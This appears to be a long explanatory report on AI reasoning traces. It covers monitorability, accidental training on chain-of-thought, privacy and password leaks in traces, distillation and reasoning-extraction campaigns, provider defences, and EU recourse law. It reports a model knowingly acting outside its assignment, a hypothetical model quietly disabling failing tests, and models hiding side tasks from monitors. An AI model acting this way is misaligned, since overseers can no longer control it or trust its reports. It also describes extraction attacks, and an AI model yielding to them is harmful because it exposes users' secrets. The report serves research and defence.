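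Even a complete set of summaries could leave out important evidence. In another of the institute's simulations, Astra often asked the user for permission before acting outside its assignment. Sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and in some of these cases the raw trace showed that it had recognised them as automated. A summary might accurately state that Astra asked for permission, received a reply and continued, yet make a knowing violation look like a misunderstanding.

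The difference in wording between Astra and Sol is just as easily lost when the reasoning is summarised. A monitor that searches for words like "bypass" depends on the model's own phrasing, which a summariser replaces. The summary could make Astra's euphemisms blunter or Sol's blunt admissions milder.

Without raw traces, outside testers also cannot tell whether a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such suspicions in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting. It had to compare this with GPT-5.5's 27.7 per cent because it had no access to Sol's traces.

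Summaries do have one advantage, in that an ordinary user may well understand more from a good summary than from the original reasoning. The institute found that Astra's reasoning is compressed and has more unclear phrases than before, though a reader can generally follow it. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the traces it published from a case of agent misbehaviour. An investigator also needs the original to check the summary.

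### Does an audience spoil the trace?

Although raw traces are much more informative, OpenAI decided to hide them from users when it introduced o1 in 2024, and admitted that this had disadvantages. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the company's hope of using the trace to "read the mind" of the model, for example to catch it manipulating a user. The model must be free to write anything for this to work, so the company can't train its traces to follow policy or to please people. Traces without that training will sometimes contain things that no company wants to show its customers.

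This argument counts against showing traces to users only if doing so leads companies to train the traces. That could plausibly happen if, for example, a user posts a screenshot of a trace that calls their question stupid, and the company starts scoring traces for politeness and later for compliance with its rules. Suppose a coding model then writes "I can't fix this, so I'll switch off the failing test", and the scorer marks this down. The model can earn a better score by fixing the code, or by switching off the test without saying so, and the second is easier. After enough training, its traces look like honest work even though it still switches off failing tests.

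*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) provides the main experimental evidence that training on reasoning traces is dangerous. Davies and Bearman's warning about penalising what a trace contains is based on this study. The danger is therefore well supported, but the claim that having an audience for traces leads companies to train on them is still a prediction.

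#### Training on traces by accident

Companies have also trained on traces without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward calculation in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a far smaller share of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training. Claude Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

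Redwood Research thinks a few hours' work would have caught the larger error. Someone could have read a hundred random samples of what the reward system received. An automated check could also change the reasoning trace, leave the rest of the episode alone, and test whether the reward changes.

OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a tool to scan its past training runs. The graders that set rewards for several models had been able to read the trace, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking they did so in 1.5 per cent of trajectories (single training attempts). OpenAI concluded that this probably did little damage, because access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the grades and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

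Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news had caused. The rest comes from a scenario that the evidence can't exclude. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalised the model only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it. Average grades and monitorability scores would barely change, but researchers would lose the only sign that something was wrong. The reviewer considered it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3 per cent, that the training had suppressed such admissions.

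None of the disclosed cases involved a company cleaning up its traces because users disliked them. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable" in its 2025 evaluations, which included three models whose full traces anyone could read, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This evidence is thin, but it gives no sign that publishing traces had made them useless for monitoring, and careless engineering has a worse record so far.

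#### Letting the summary take the pressure

A provider can use a separate summariser to show users a summary of the reasoning without changing the raw trace that its monitor reads. It can train the summariser to be polite and to leave out dangerous details, because nobody uses the summariser's tone to judge the reasoning model's intentions.

This answers most of the objection to showing users any reasoning, as long as the company doesn't train the reasoning model on reactions to the summary. If users rate a response partly on its summary, and those ratings are used to reward the reasoning model, the model will lose reward for thoughts that lead to an unpleasant summary, which indirectly restores the pressure on its reasoning.

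A summariser can't protect the trace from the effects of training on answers, which every company does. Redwood Research points to evidence that rewarding a model for its outputs also changes its reasoning trace, and suspects that this does more harm than the small accidents. Models can also inherit the problem by learning from the outputs of earlier ones. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. Redwood Research attributes this largely to spillover from answers to reasoning, because Anthropic's models don't sharply separate the two. If the guess is right, a provider could hide every raw trace, make no mistakes with its graders, and still end up with traces that read like polished answers.

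## What can go wrong when people can read the reasoning?

A trace is useful to a monitor because the model writes down whatever information it is using. For the same reason, a trace can expose details the model keeps out of its answer, such as the customer's purchases and the £100 refund rule in the bank example.

### Private details

Much of the later work on this problem builds on an experiment in *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, from names to health conditions, and had models act as these people's assistants. The models had to decide whether to share a given detail in a given situation, such as the person's age when booking a restaurant table. The researchers also told the models to use placeholders instead of personal details in their reasoning.

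The eight reasoning models tested mostly ignored this instruction. Depending on the model, private details appeared in 19 to 78 per cent of traces, and for most models the figure was about half. Even DeepSeek-R1, which followed the instruction best, used placeholders in only 5 per cent of its traces.

In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, about three quarters of these leaks were simple recollection, as when a model that had to decide whether to share someone's age began by writing the age down. When the researchers increased the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models' answers revealed less private data, but such data appeared in their traces about 12 percentage points more often, so an answer that reveals little is a poor guide to what the trace contains.

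In this experiment the details belonged to the person the assistant was working for, who would suffer little harm from reading their own age. The danger is greater when someone else can read the reasoning. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested assistants for settings such as a hospital portal and a tax office. The system prompt contained invented records for three people and forbade the model to disclose one person's data to another. One of the three then logged in and tried to get someone else's data.

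Depending on the model, 3 to 49 per cent of replies included protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked anything in its answers, but half of its replies exposed protected records when the reasoning was counted. The smaller Olmo 3 7B Think copied records in up to 32 per cent of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

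Gemma 4 31B exposed records in only 3 per cent of replies, so a reasoning model doesn't have to leak at the rates that Green and colleagues found. But when the user asked for something that had to be worked out from a record, such as an age difference, the Gemma 4 models usually declined to answer but still restated the record in their reasoning more than 60 per cent of the time. Both studies used invented people and open-weight models, so neither shows how often the leading closed models leak records in their raw reasoning.

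A trace can also contain private facts that nobody gave the model directly. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents piece together sensitive conclusions from scattered information. Turning on reasoning reduced the leak rate in final answers from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent, but some of the conclusions then appeared only in the trace.

### Confidential instructions

A model often restates a rule to apply it, and the user may not be allowed to see that rule. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 scenarios in which the system prompt contained a secret and a password. The model was allowed to reveal the secret only to a user who supplied the password, and was never allowed to reveal the password.

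Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused every user who asked directly without the password, but the reasoning summaries that Google returned with the answers often contained the password. In one scenario, a user asked for a campfire story and admitted to having forgotten the password. The model politely refused, but the summary above its answer gave the story's title and the password, "EnchantedEvening", which the user could then have typed in.

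Paraphrasing hidden instructions can do nearly as much damage as quoting them. If the bank's assistant writes that a charge is small enough to refund without investigation, a dishonest customer learns that there is a threshold and can find it with a few small claims. Some hidden instructions don't deserve this protection, though. Grok's traces have exposed instructions that the public had an interest in seeing.

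### Dangerous detail before a refusal

A model may work through a harmful request before deciding to refuse it. When a user asked how to poison someone's food, the open-weight model GLM-Z1-9B refused and suggested contacting a crisis hotline, but in its reasoning it had already considered dosage and how to avoid detection. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) report this example in *Chain of Risk*. They gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 models, and two AI judges scored the reasoning and the answers separately for 20 kinds of harm, on a scale from 1 to 5.

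On average, the reasoning scored worse than the answers for every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the largest difference, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was less than 0.03 points. Serious failures were rare and came mostly from a few small models. The typical trace is therefore hardly more dangerous than its answer, and the main concern is the occasional trace that contains real instructions. The scores for Gemini and Claude may make their reasoning look safer than it is, because the judges probably saw only summaries of it.

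An occasional bad trace matters more when a more capable model wrote it. A leading model's advice on poisons is more likely to work than a small model's, which may well be wrong. The judges rated how harmful the text was but did not test whether anyone could use it.

A visible trace can also help an attacker by showing how the model arrived at a refusal.

### Where traces end up

People other than the user often read the reasoning too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone may later access stored traces through monitoring, debugging or review tools. Suppose an engineer at the bank switches on full logging to investigate a fault. The logs would then hold customers' purchases and past disputes, and anyone who can open the debugging tool could read them, possibly long after the chat has ended. A customer might also post the whole conversation online,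 including the trace, to complain about the refund, which would publish their own purchases and the bank's £100 rule.

Operators can't always avoid the problem by discarding the trace, since an agent that runs on DeepSeek's or Mistral's service needs its plain-text reasoning back until the task is finished. While that reasoning remains in the conversation, the model can repeat it. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing the other person's record from the system prompt after the first reply and asking the model what it had found. In 8 of 57 conversations, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the missing record from its own earlier reasoning. Most of the other models almost never did, but deleting a record at its source may not delete it from the conversation.

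Storing reasoning in encrypted blocks can still expose private data. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered passwords and personal data from encrypted blocks in session logs that developers had published without knowing what the blocks contained (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*).

A cautious company that kept only the answers would leave its monitors with much less evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a model acknowledged in its reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced it. A monitor that saw only the answers would have missed 55.4 per cent of these cases, and more than 90 per cent for two of the models. Restricting who can open the logs and deleting them after a set period would reduce the exposure while leaving monitors more evidence.

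### Filtering the trace

A company can filter sensitive passages out of the copy that readers see and keep the full raw trace for its monitors. This protects readers only if the filter finds the right passages.

Ahrend and colleagues asked six models for personal details, either plainly or with an instruction to explain each step. The instruction raised the average leak rate from 52.3 to 86.3 per cent. They then compared five filters for personal data on the models' output. Claude Opus, acting as a judge, caught the most leaks, about 85 per cent. GLiNER2, a much smaller model built to recognise things like names and account numbers, caught 56 per cent but did better on a score that gave most weight to credit card and social security numbers.

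No filter was best for every model. On the weighted score, where 1 is perfect, Opus scored over 0.99 as a filter for text from Llama and Mixtral models but only 0.26 for text from DeepSeek-R1. The best filter for R1 was a set of simple pattern-matching rules, which scored 0.64. The researchers suspect that R1 rewords personal data in its long reasoning in ways that filters miss. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter tested on one model will work on another.

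Filters for harmful content also have trouble judging reasoning traces. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters on prompts, reasoning traces and answers, using a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. For 14 of the 18, traces were the hardest of the three to judge. The best filter for traces scored 84 per cent on them, close to its 86 per cent on answers. But WildGuard scored only 60 per cent on traces, compared with 86 per cent on prompts.

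A more serious weakness is that the filters could rarely identify the text that made a trace unsafe. Even the best one scored below 15 per cent on a measure of how well the passages it flagged matched the correct ones. A filter that recognises an unsafe trace but can't locate the unsafe text has to block the whole trace, including the parts that would have helped the user.

Redacting a model's reasoning before it writes its answer can also make the answer less useful. Green and colleagues let models finish reasoning, replaced the private details with placeholders, and then had the models write their answers. The answers became 3.13 points more private on average but 8.13 points less useful. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this with a redactor that had a list of the secrets and so missed none in the reasoning. Usefulness still fell in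 8 of 12 tests. A company can avoid this loss by redacting only the copy it displays. But if an operator redacts a plain-text trace and then sends it back to the model for the next step, as it might with DeepSeek, usefulness will probably fall again.

### Summarising the trace

Summarising a reasoning trace doesn't automatically remove its secrets, as the Gemini passwords show, although a summary could in principle omit them all and keep the useful part of the reasoning. If a trace is largely about a password, an accurate summary will naturally mention the password.

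That test dates from 2025, and a provider could improve on its results by giving the summariser the operator's confidentiality rules or by filtering the summary as well. But stricter summaries would be worse evidence for anyone monitoring the assistant, because a summariser that leaves out the hotel booking may also leave out the doubt about the hotel's name.

### Training the model to leave things out

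Puerto and colleagues tried to solve the problem by teaching models to follow instructions while they reason. They trained six small models on math problems with instructions about the form of the reasoning, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy, but the models also got better at following privacy instructions. Their privacy scores rose by about 22 points on average on each of two benchmarks, and by as much as 52 points for Qwen 3 14B on one of them.

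All six models became worse at mathematics. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy fell from 45 to 28 per cent, although it became better at releasing a secret to users who gave the correct password. The researchers attribute part of the loss to their small training set. A bank might accept this trade-off for an assistant that looks up accounts, but not for one that calculates mortgage payments.

Another method steers the model's internal state away from patterns associated with unsafe text as the model runs. Li, Hou and colleagues tried this on three small open models and cut the number of unsafe traces by 29 to 77 per cent on one set of prompts. One model kept nearly 98 per cent of its general ability, while the others lost more. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models can't use it themselves.

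Both remedies change the raw trace, which monitors rely on. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that a version of gpt-oss-20b trained to control its reasoning was harder to monitor than the original, even when the researchers did not ask it to hide anything. Its shorter traces explained only part of the difference. The trained model appeared to complete side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning, and when the researchers did ask it to hide them, the monitor's score often fell close to zero. A model that can leave out a customer's diagnosis on request can probably leave out other things, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra raised the same concern.

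However, some evidence suggests that training a model to reason more safely need not make its reasoning incoherent. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) trained a model to make individual segments of its reasoning safer and then had GPT-4o grade its work on mathematics problems. The graded quality of the reasoning improved, and the share of answers that followed from the reasoning rose from 52.8 to 66.4 per cent. But a coherent solution to a mathematics problem doesn't show that the model would still write down a plan to cheat.

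The risk is probably smaller if the model is trained to leave out only the private details themselves. A monitor rarely needs to see a patient's diagnosis, but it may need to see that the model used one to decide about a job application. That would still be visible if the model wrote a placeholder for the diagnosis, but not if it were trained never to mention health.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

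A model can't leak information it never received. Sam and colleagues suggest that separate software should check passwords, and that models should perhaps have no access to confidential information. Otroshi Shahreza advises against giving a model other people's records without further safeguards.

The bank could follow this advice by letting the assistant open only the account of the customer who has logged in. Ordinary software could apply the £100 rule and report only whether the charge qualifies for an automatic refund. The assistant then couldn't reveal the rule, but it also couldn't notice when the software had applied it wrongly. Its trace wouldn't show why a charge had failed to qualify, so the bank would have to record the reason separately. The bank would still need to protect the customer's purchase records, because the assistant needs them to judge the dispute.

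## Does hiding the reasoning stop others from copying the model?

Hiding a model's reasoning trace makes copying slower and more expensive but hasn't stopped it. Providers hide the trace because the secret they want to protect is how the model reasons, and they can't keep that away from the model as an operator can with a refund rule. In 2026 outsiders recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Another experiment suggests that a copier may not need the hidden text, because the summaries that providers release can sometimes substitute for it.

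### What a copier wants

In distillation, a student model learns to predict a teacher model's responses token by token, and picks up some of the teacher's skill. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stressed that the technique is legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They objected to adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the responses of another company's model without permission, often through networks of false accounts.

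Reasoning traces are better training data than answers because they show the method. Suppose a competitor wanted to copy the assistant that refused to refund the £84 hotel charge. A model trained on ten thousand of its replies would mostly learn to refuse politely, while one trained on ten thousand of its traces could learn to look for earlier disputes, compare the dates and notice when two hotel names don't quite match. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) ranks the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent forms of the problem.

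Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 accounts. A single request can look innocent. One of Anthropic's examples asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with transparent reasoning, as any customer might. The request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

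The September advisory named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said they had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy.

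### Two reasons for hiding the trace

Providers have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic complains that distillation lets rivals imitate leading models in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other American companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats distillation as a national concern. It argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each new generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research.

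Providers also want to prevent copying for safety reasons. A copier collects examples of the skills it wants and has no reason to collect refusals, so the copied model may learn to find flaws in software without learning when to decline. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers have released distilled models without proportionate safeguards. It gives the Chinese company Zhipu as an example, saying that Zhipu distilled the cyber skills of leading American models.

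The safety argument for hiding a model's reasoning is strongest for dangerous skills that open-weight models don't yet have. Where an open-weight model already has the skill, hiding a closed model's reasoning protects the provider's business but hardly anyone else. A provider would usually choose the same policy for either reason, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it was chosen for safety or for business.

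OpenAI's usage policies, revised in November 2026, forbid customers to use OpenAI's models or their outputs to build a substitute for those models, even if customers use them only to grade or filter training data, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. As reported, the ban depends on whether the new model would compete with OpenAI's, regardless of how well the new model's developer protects it.

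O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to work out what an agent did. The trace is also often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so if customers see less of it, O'Shei argues, a faulty process runs for longer before anybody notices. This is a good argument against hiding traces from the companies that depend on them. It is weaker against the defences that OpenAI announced that month, which mostly close off unauthorised access to text that OpenAI was already withholding. The safety argument explains why a provider would hide traces from anonymous accounts much better than it explains why a provider would hide them from a bank with a contract and a known address.

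### How hidden reasoning got out

Customers of closed models already hold the complete reasoning, in encrypted blocks that they send back with each request. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that they could recover the text of these blocks without breaking the encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each appeared to use the same key for every block, so a provider's servers would accept a block in a different conversation, from a different customer, and often for a different model. The researchers did this through cheaper models with weaker safeguards against disclosing reasoning.

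The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so they couldn't prove that the copies were exact. Instead, they checked the length of the recovered text. On 120 programming problems, it was usually about as long as the reasoning the provider had billed them for, and it was more detailed than the official summaries.

The providers made the blocks portable so that a customer could switch models in the middle of a task without losing the reasoning. But Anthropic had already restricted this for its strongest model, Claude Fable 5. Among the Claude models that the researchers tested in July, only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's reasoning. The newsletter weijinresearch responded to the study by asking where vendors rank safety when it conflicts with product design and business. That's a fair question, since the safer design was available and at least one provider was already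 using it.

The harm went beyond copying. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding agents. They may first remove passwords from the readable text, but they can't clean the encrypted blocks because they can't read them. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. Those from genuine user sessions included 62 keys to online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Some of the personal data came from the model's stored memory of the user, who had never typed it in that session. The researchers also recovered dangerous details from the reasoning behind refusals, and showed that an attacker could hide malicious instructions for an agent inside a block.

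Encryption left some people worse off than plain text would have, because someone who publishes a readable trace can at least see the password in it.

#### The campaign of July 2026

Other people were already using a similar weakness before the study appeared. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an organised attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

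OpenAI said the operators had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning where they could read it. It said they had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or reached stored user conversations. The prompt counts cover attempts, so they don't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. That may well be justified, but it means readers have to rely on OpenAI's word about a competitor.

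OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the fault that had let users carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another. It warned that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. Its repairs weren't quite complete. In late October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI shortens long conversations, which let researchers move reasoning between models.

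### What the providers changed

The main fix, which Anthropic describes in *Preserved thinking*, is that its servers now check whether a reasoning block has come back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 generation of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

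Anthropic has also bound blocks to accounts on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use the reasoning inside. A stranger who finds a block from one of these models in the published logs can no longer get its contents from Anthropic's servers. The binding also stops distillers from moving their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

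OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2. If a customer alters an earlier message, OpenAI's servers discard the reasoning that came after it. They also discard reasoning that a customer moves to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes this as one of several defences. OpenAI also trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. Separate classifiers, models that sort text into allowed and forbidden, check inputs and outputs. The company also looks for groups of accounts that work together, and removes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

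To test the defences, OpenAI had six AI models act as attackers and adapt their approach to the responses they got. The models had only the information available to an outside customer. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier question succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its launch defences and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for extracting the reasoning behind the current question fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

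These are large improvements, although OpenAI measured them itself and changed both the model and the defences between the two tests. If the rates for earlier questions applied to the 16,000 prompts from those two days in July, about 8,600 would have succeeded before the changes and about 32 after them. Thirty-two traces are too few to be useful for training a model, but an attacker with new accounts every week could collect more over time, so OpenAI needs to remove accounts as well as refuse requests.

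Anthropic reported in October that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, though it called the evidence early. This figure describes real traffic, so it is more relevant than results from a simulated attack but harder to verify. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, and the most skilful distillers are presumably the hardest to detect.

### What the changes break

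Many honest developers rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, and the new checks can't distinguish them from people trying to copy the model. An agent that works for hours accumulates more text than is practical to send each time, so its developer replaces old messages with a summary or truncates long tool results. Other developers change the list of tools halfway through a task or insert reminders into the standing instructions.

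The bank's software might also delete the customer's account history from the conversation once the assistant has used it, to save money or to protect the customer. With Claude Fable 5.2, the next request would then fail unless the bank had chosen to drop affected reasoning. In that case, the request would go through, but the assistant would continue without its doubt about the hotel's name. With GPT-6.2, it would lose the doubt automatically. Losing the reasoning would benefit the customer in one way, because any account details repeated in it would disappear along with the record.

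A model that loses its reasoning has to work things out again, so it uses more tokens, takes longer and may give a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the end of a conversation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer tools for shortening one without losing the recent reasoning. Anthropic also has a beta feature for changing tools midway. These workarounds seem reasonable, and leaving the history unchanged lets Anthropic reuse its earlier processing, which makes requests cheaper and faster. But they make developers more dependent on the provider. A company that wrote its own software for managing long conversations, perhaps so that it could work with several providers' models, may now have to replace it with each provider's version.

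Anthropic says the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, but a customer may have to pay for a blocked request even without getting a response, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). For a company that makes a million legitimate requests a month, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly a thousand wrongly blocked. OpenAI's document gives no such figure, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so outsiders cannot tell how many legitimate requests its defences block.

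OpenAI now also requires companies to apply for approval before they resell direct access to its models. A bank that builds a model into its own app doesn't need approval.

### Can a copier manage with summaries?

The discussion so far concerns the exact trace. But if the summaries that providers willingly release are nearly as good for training, even protecting the trace perfectly would achieve little. Two experiments from autumn 2026 address this question, and their results appear to disagree.

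#### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI had a teacher model of GPT-6 Astra's class do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two student models from the same starting model, one on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the exact reasoning traces. After giving both a small amount of reinforcement learning, OpenAI tested them on two benchmarks of cyber skill. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers.

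| Stage of training | Limit on the student's reasoning | Benchmark | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Highest | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning | Highest | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | Highest (about 520,000 tokens) | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
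| After reinforcement learning | Highest (about 520,000 tokens) | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on exact traces did clearly better when the students could reason at length, but the one trained on summaries did better when they could reason only briefly. OpenAI concluded that a large collection of traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills that go beyond the original tasks, and that protecting traces therefore limits the spread of dangerous capabilities.

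#### The Oxford experiment

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier research for testing defences by measuring the student model straight after distillation. A real copier would keep training the student with reinforcement learning, and a defence that looked good after distillation may no longer work by then.

This is because distillation and reinforcement learning help the student in different ways. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the student sometimes produces one. Suppose a student solves a certain problem in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. When one does, reinforcement learning can reward it and make success more frequent. The researchers found that distillation mainly increased the number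 of problems that students could solve at least occasionally, and that reinforcement learning then made them more reliable. A trace can therefore be useful for distillation without matching what the teacher really wrote, as long as it helps the student solve the problem occasionally.

The researchers tested this first with open models, where they could see the real traces. One model summarised the teacher's reasoning, and a small, weak model expanded the summaries into full-length solutions. A student trained on these expansions did worse at first than one trained on the real traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder sets of mathematics problems. The researchers focused on these sets because real copiers probably target difficult problems, where the teacher is far ahead of the student. On an easier set, students trained on expanded summaries sometimes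 lost more of their existing abilities than those trained on the real traces.

They then did the same with the summaries and answers that customers get from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they compared the results with those of students trained on full hidden traces, which they had obtained through the weakness in the encrypted blocks. The two groups of students again performed similarly after reinforcement learning. They couldn't make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already closed the weakness.

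#### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably that OpenAI trained its student on the summaries as they were, while the Oxford team had them expanded first. A student picks up the length of its examples as well as their content, so one trained only on summaries will tend to reason briefly. That helps when space is short but is a disadvantage when the student has half a million tokens to use. OpenAI's scores show this pattern. Some of the advantage of exact traces may therefore come from their length, which a copier can partly restore by using a cheap model to expand the summaries.

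The amount of reinforcement learning may also matter, since OpenAI's students had only a little. Its effect in OpenAI's figures is mixed. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on exact traces scored nearly nine times as much as the other student before reinforcement learning, but only about a quarter more afterward. On ExploitBench, its lead grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points. More reinforcement learning might have closed the gap, but these results don't show that it would have.

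The Oxford team also worked on an easier subject, mathematics. Each step in a mathematical solution follows from the one before, so even a weak model can often fill in what a summary skips. An agent that looks for flaws in software reacts to what the program does, and a summary like "tested several inputs" omits information that a model can't infer. Javaheri and colleagues believe their method would also work on long agent tasks, but they didn't test it. Their student models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and they didn't try the method on the providers' strongest models, partly for safety reasons.

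Together, the experiments suggest that hiding exact traces gives little protection for mathematics and somewhat more for long, practical work such as hacking, where the safety argument also matters most. OpenAI could test this by giving its student model expanded summaries and much more reinforcement learning. It has said it will try other student models and training methods.

Providers could also make their summaries vaguer, but customers would lose the same information as the copiers. Distorting the text works no better. Javaheri and colleagues examined a method that subtly distorts a teacher model's output to spoil it for training, and found that student models recovered almost completely from mild distortion after reinforcement learning. Stronger distortion did lasting harm to the students, but only by making the teacher itself very bad.

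Some see more hope in detecting copying campaigns across many requests while they are under way, though this is difficult when the requests come from thousands of accounts in different places. Detection would also help against copiers who never ask for reasoning and use a closed model only to grade their own model's work. Another option is to refuse whole subjects. Claude Fable 5 declined cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve its own model's cyber skills. However, honest security researchers who use the same model don't get an answer either.

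## What does a person affected by an AI decision need to see?

A customer who disputes one refusal may need only a few lines of the model's reasoning, if those lines contain the mistake, whereas someone copying the model needs thousands of traces. The customer wants recourse. For that, they have to know that a company used AI on their case, and learn the main reasons in enough detail to recognise a wrong fact and get it corrected. They also have to reach a human who can change the decision. If the company still refuses, the evidence has to exist when a regulator or court asks for it.

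These steps depend on one another. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC writes, "A right to complain without actionable information is not effective."

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of these steps for decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view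 and contest the result. Article 15 also gives people a right to see their personal data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

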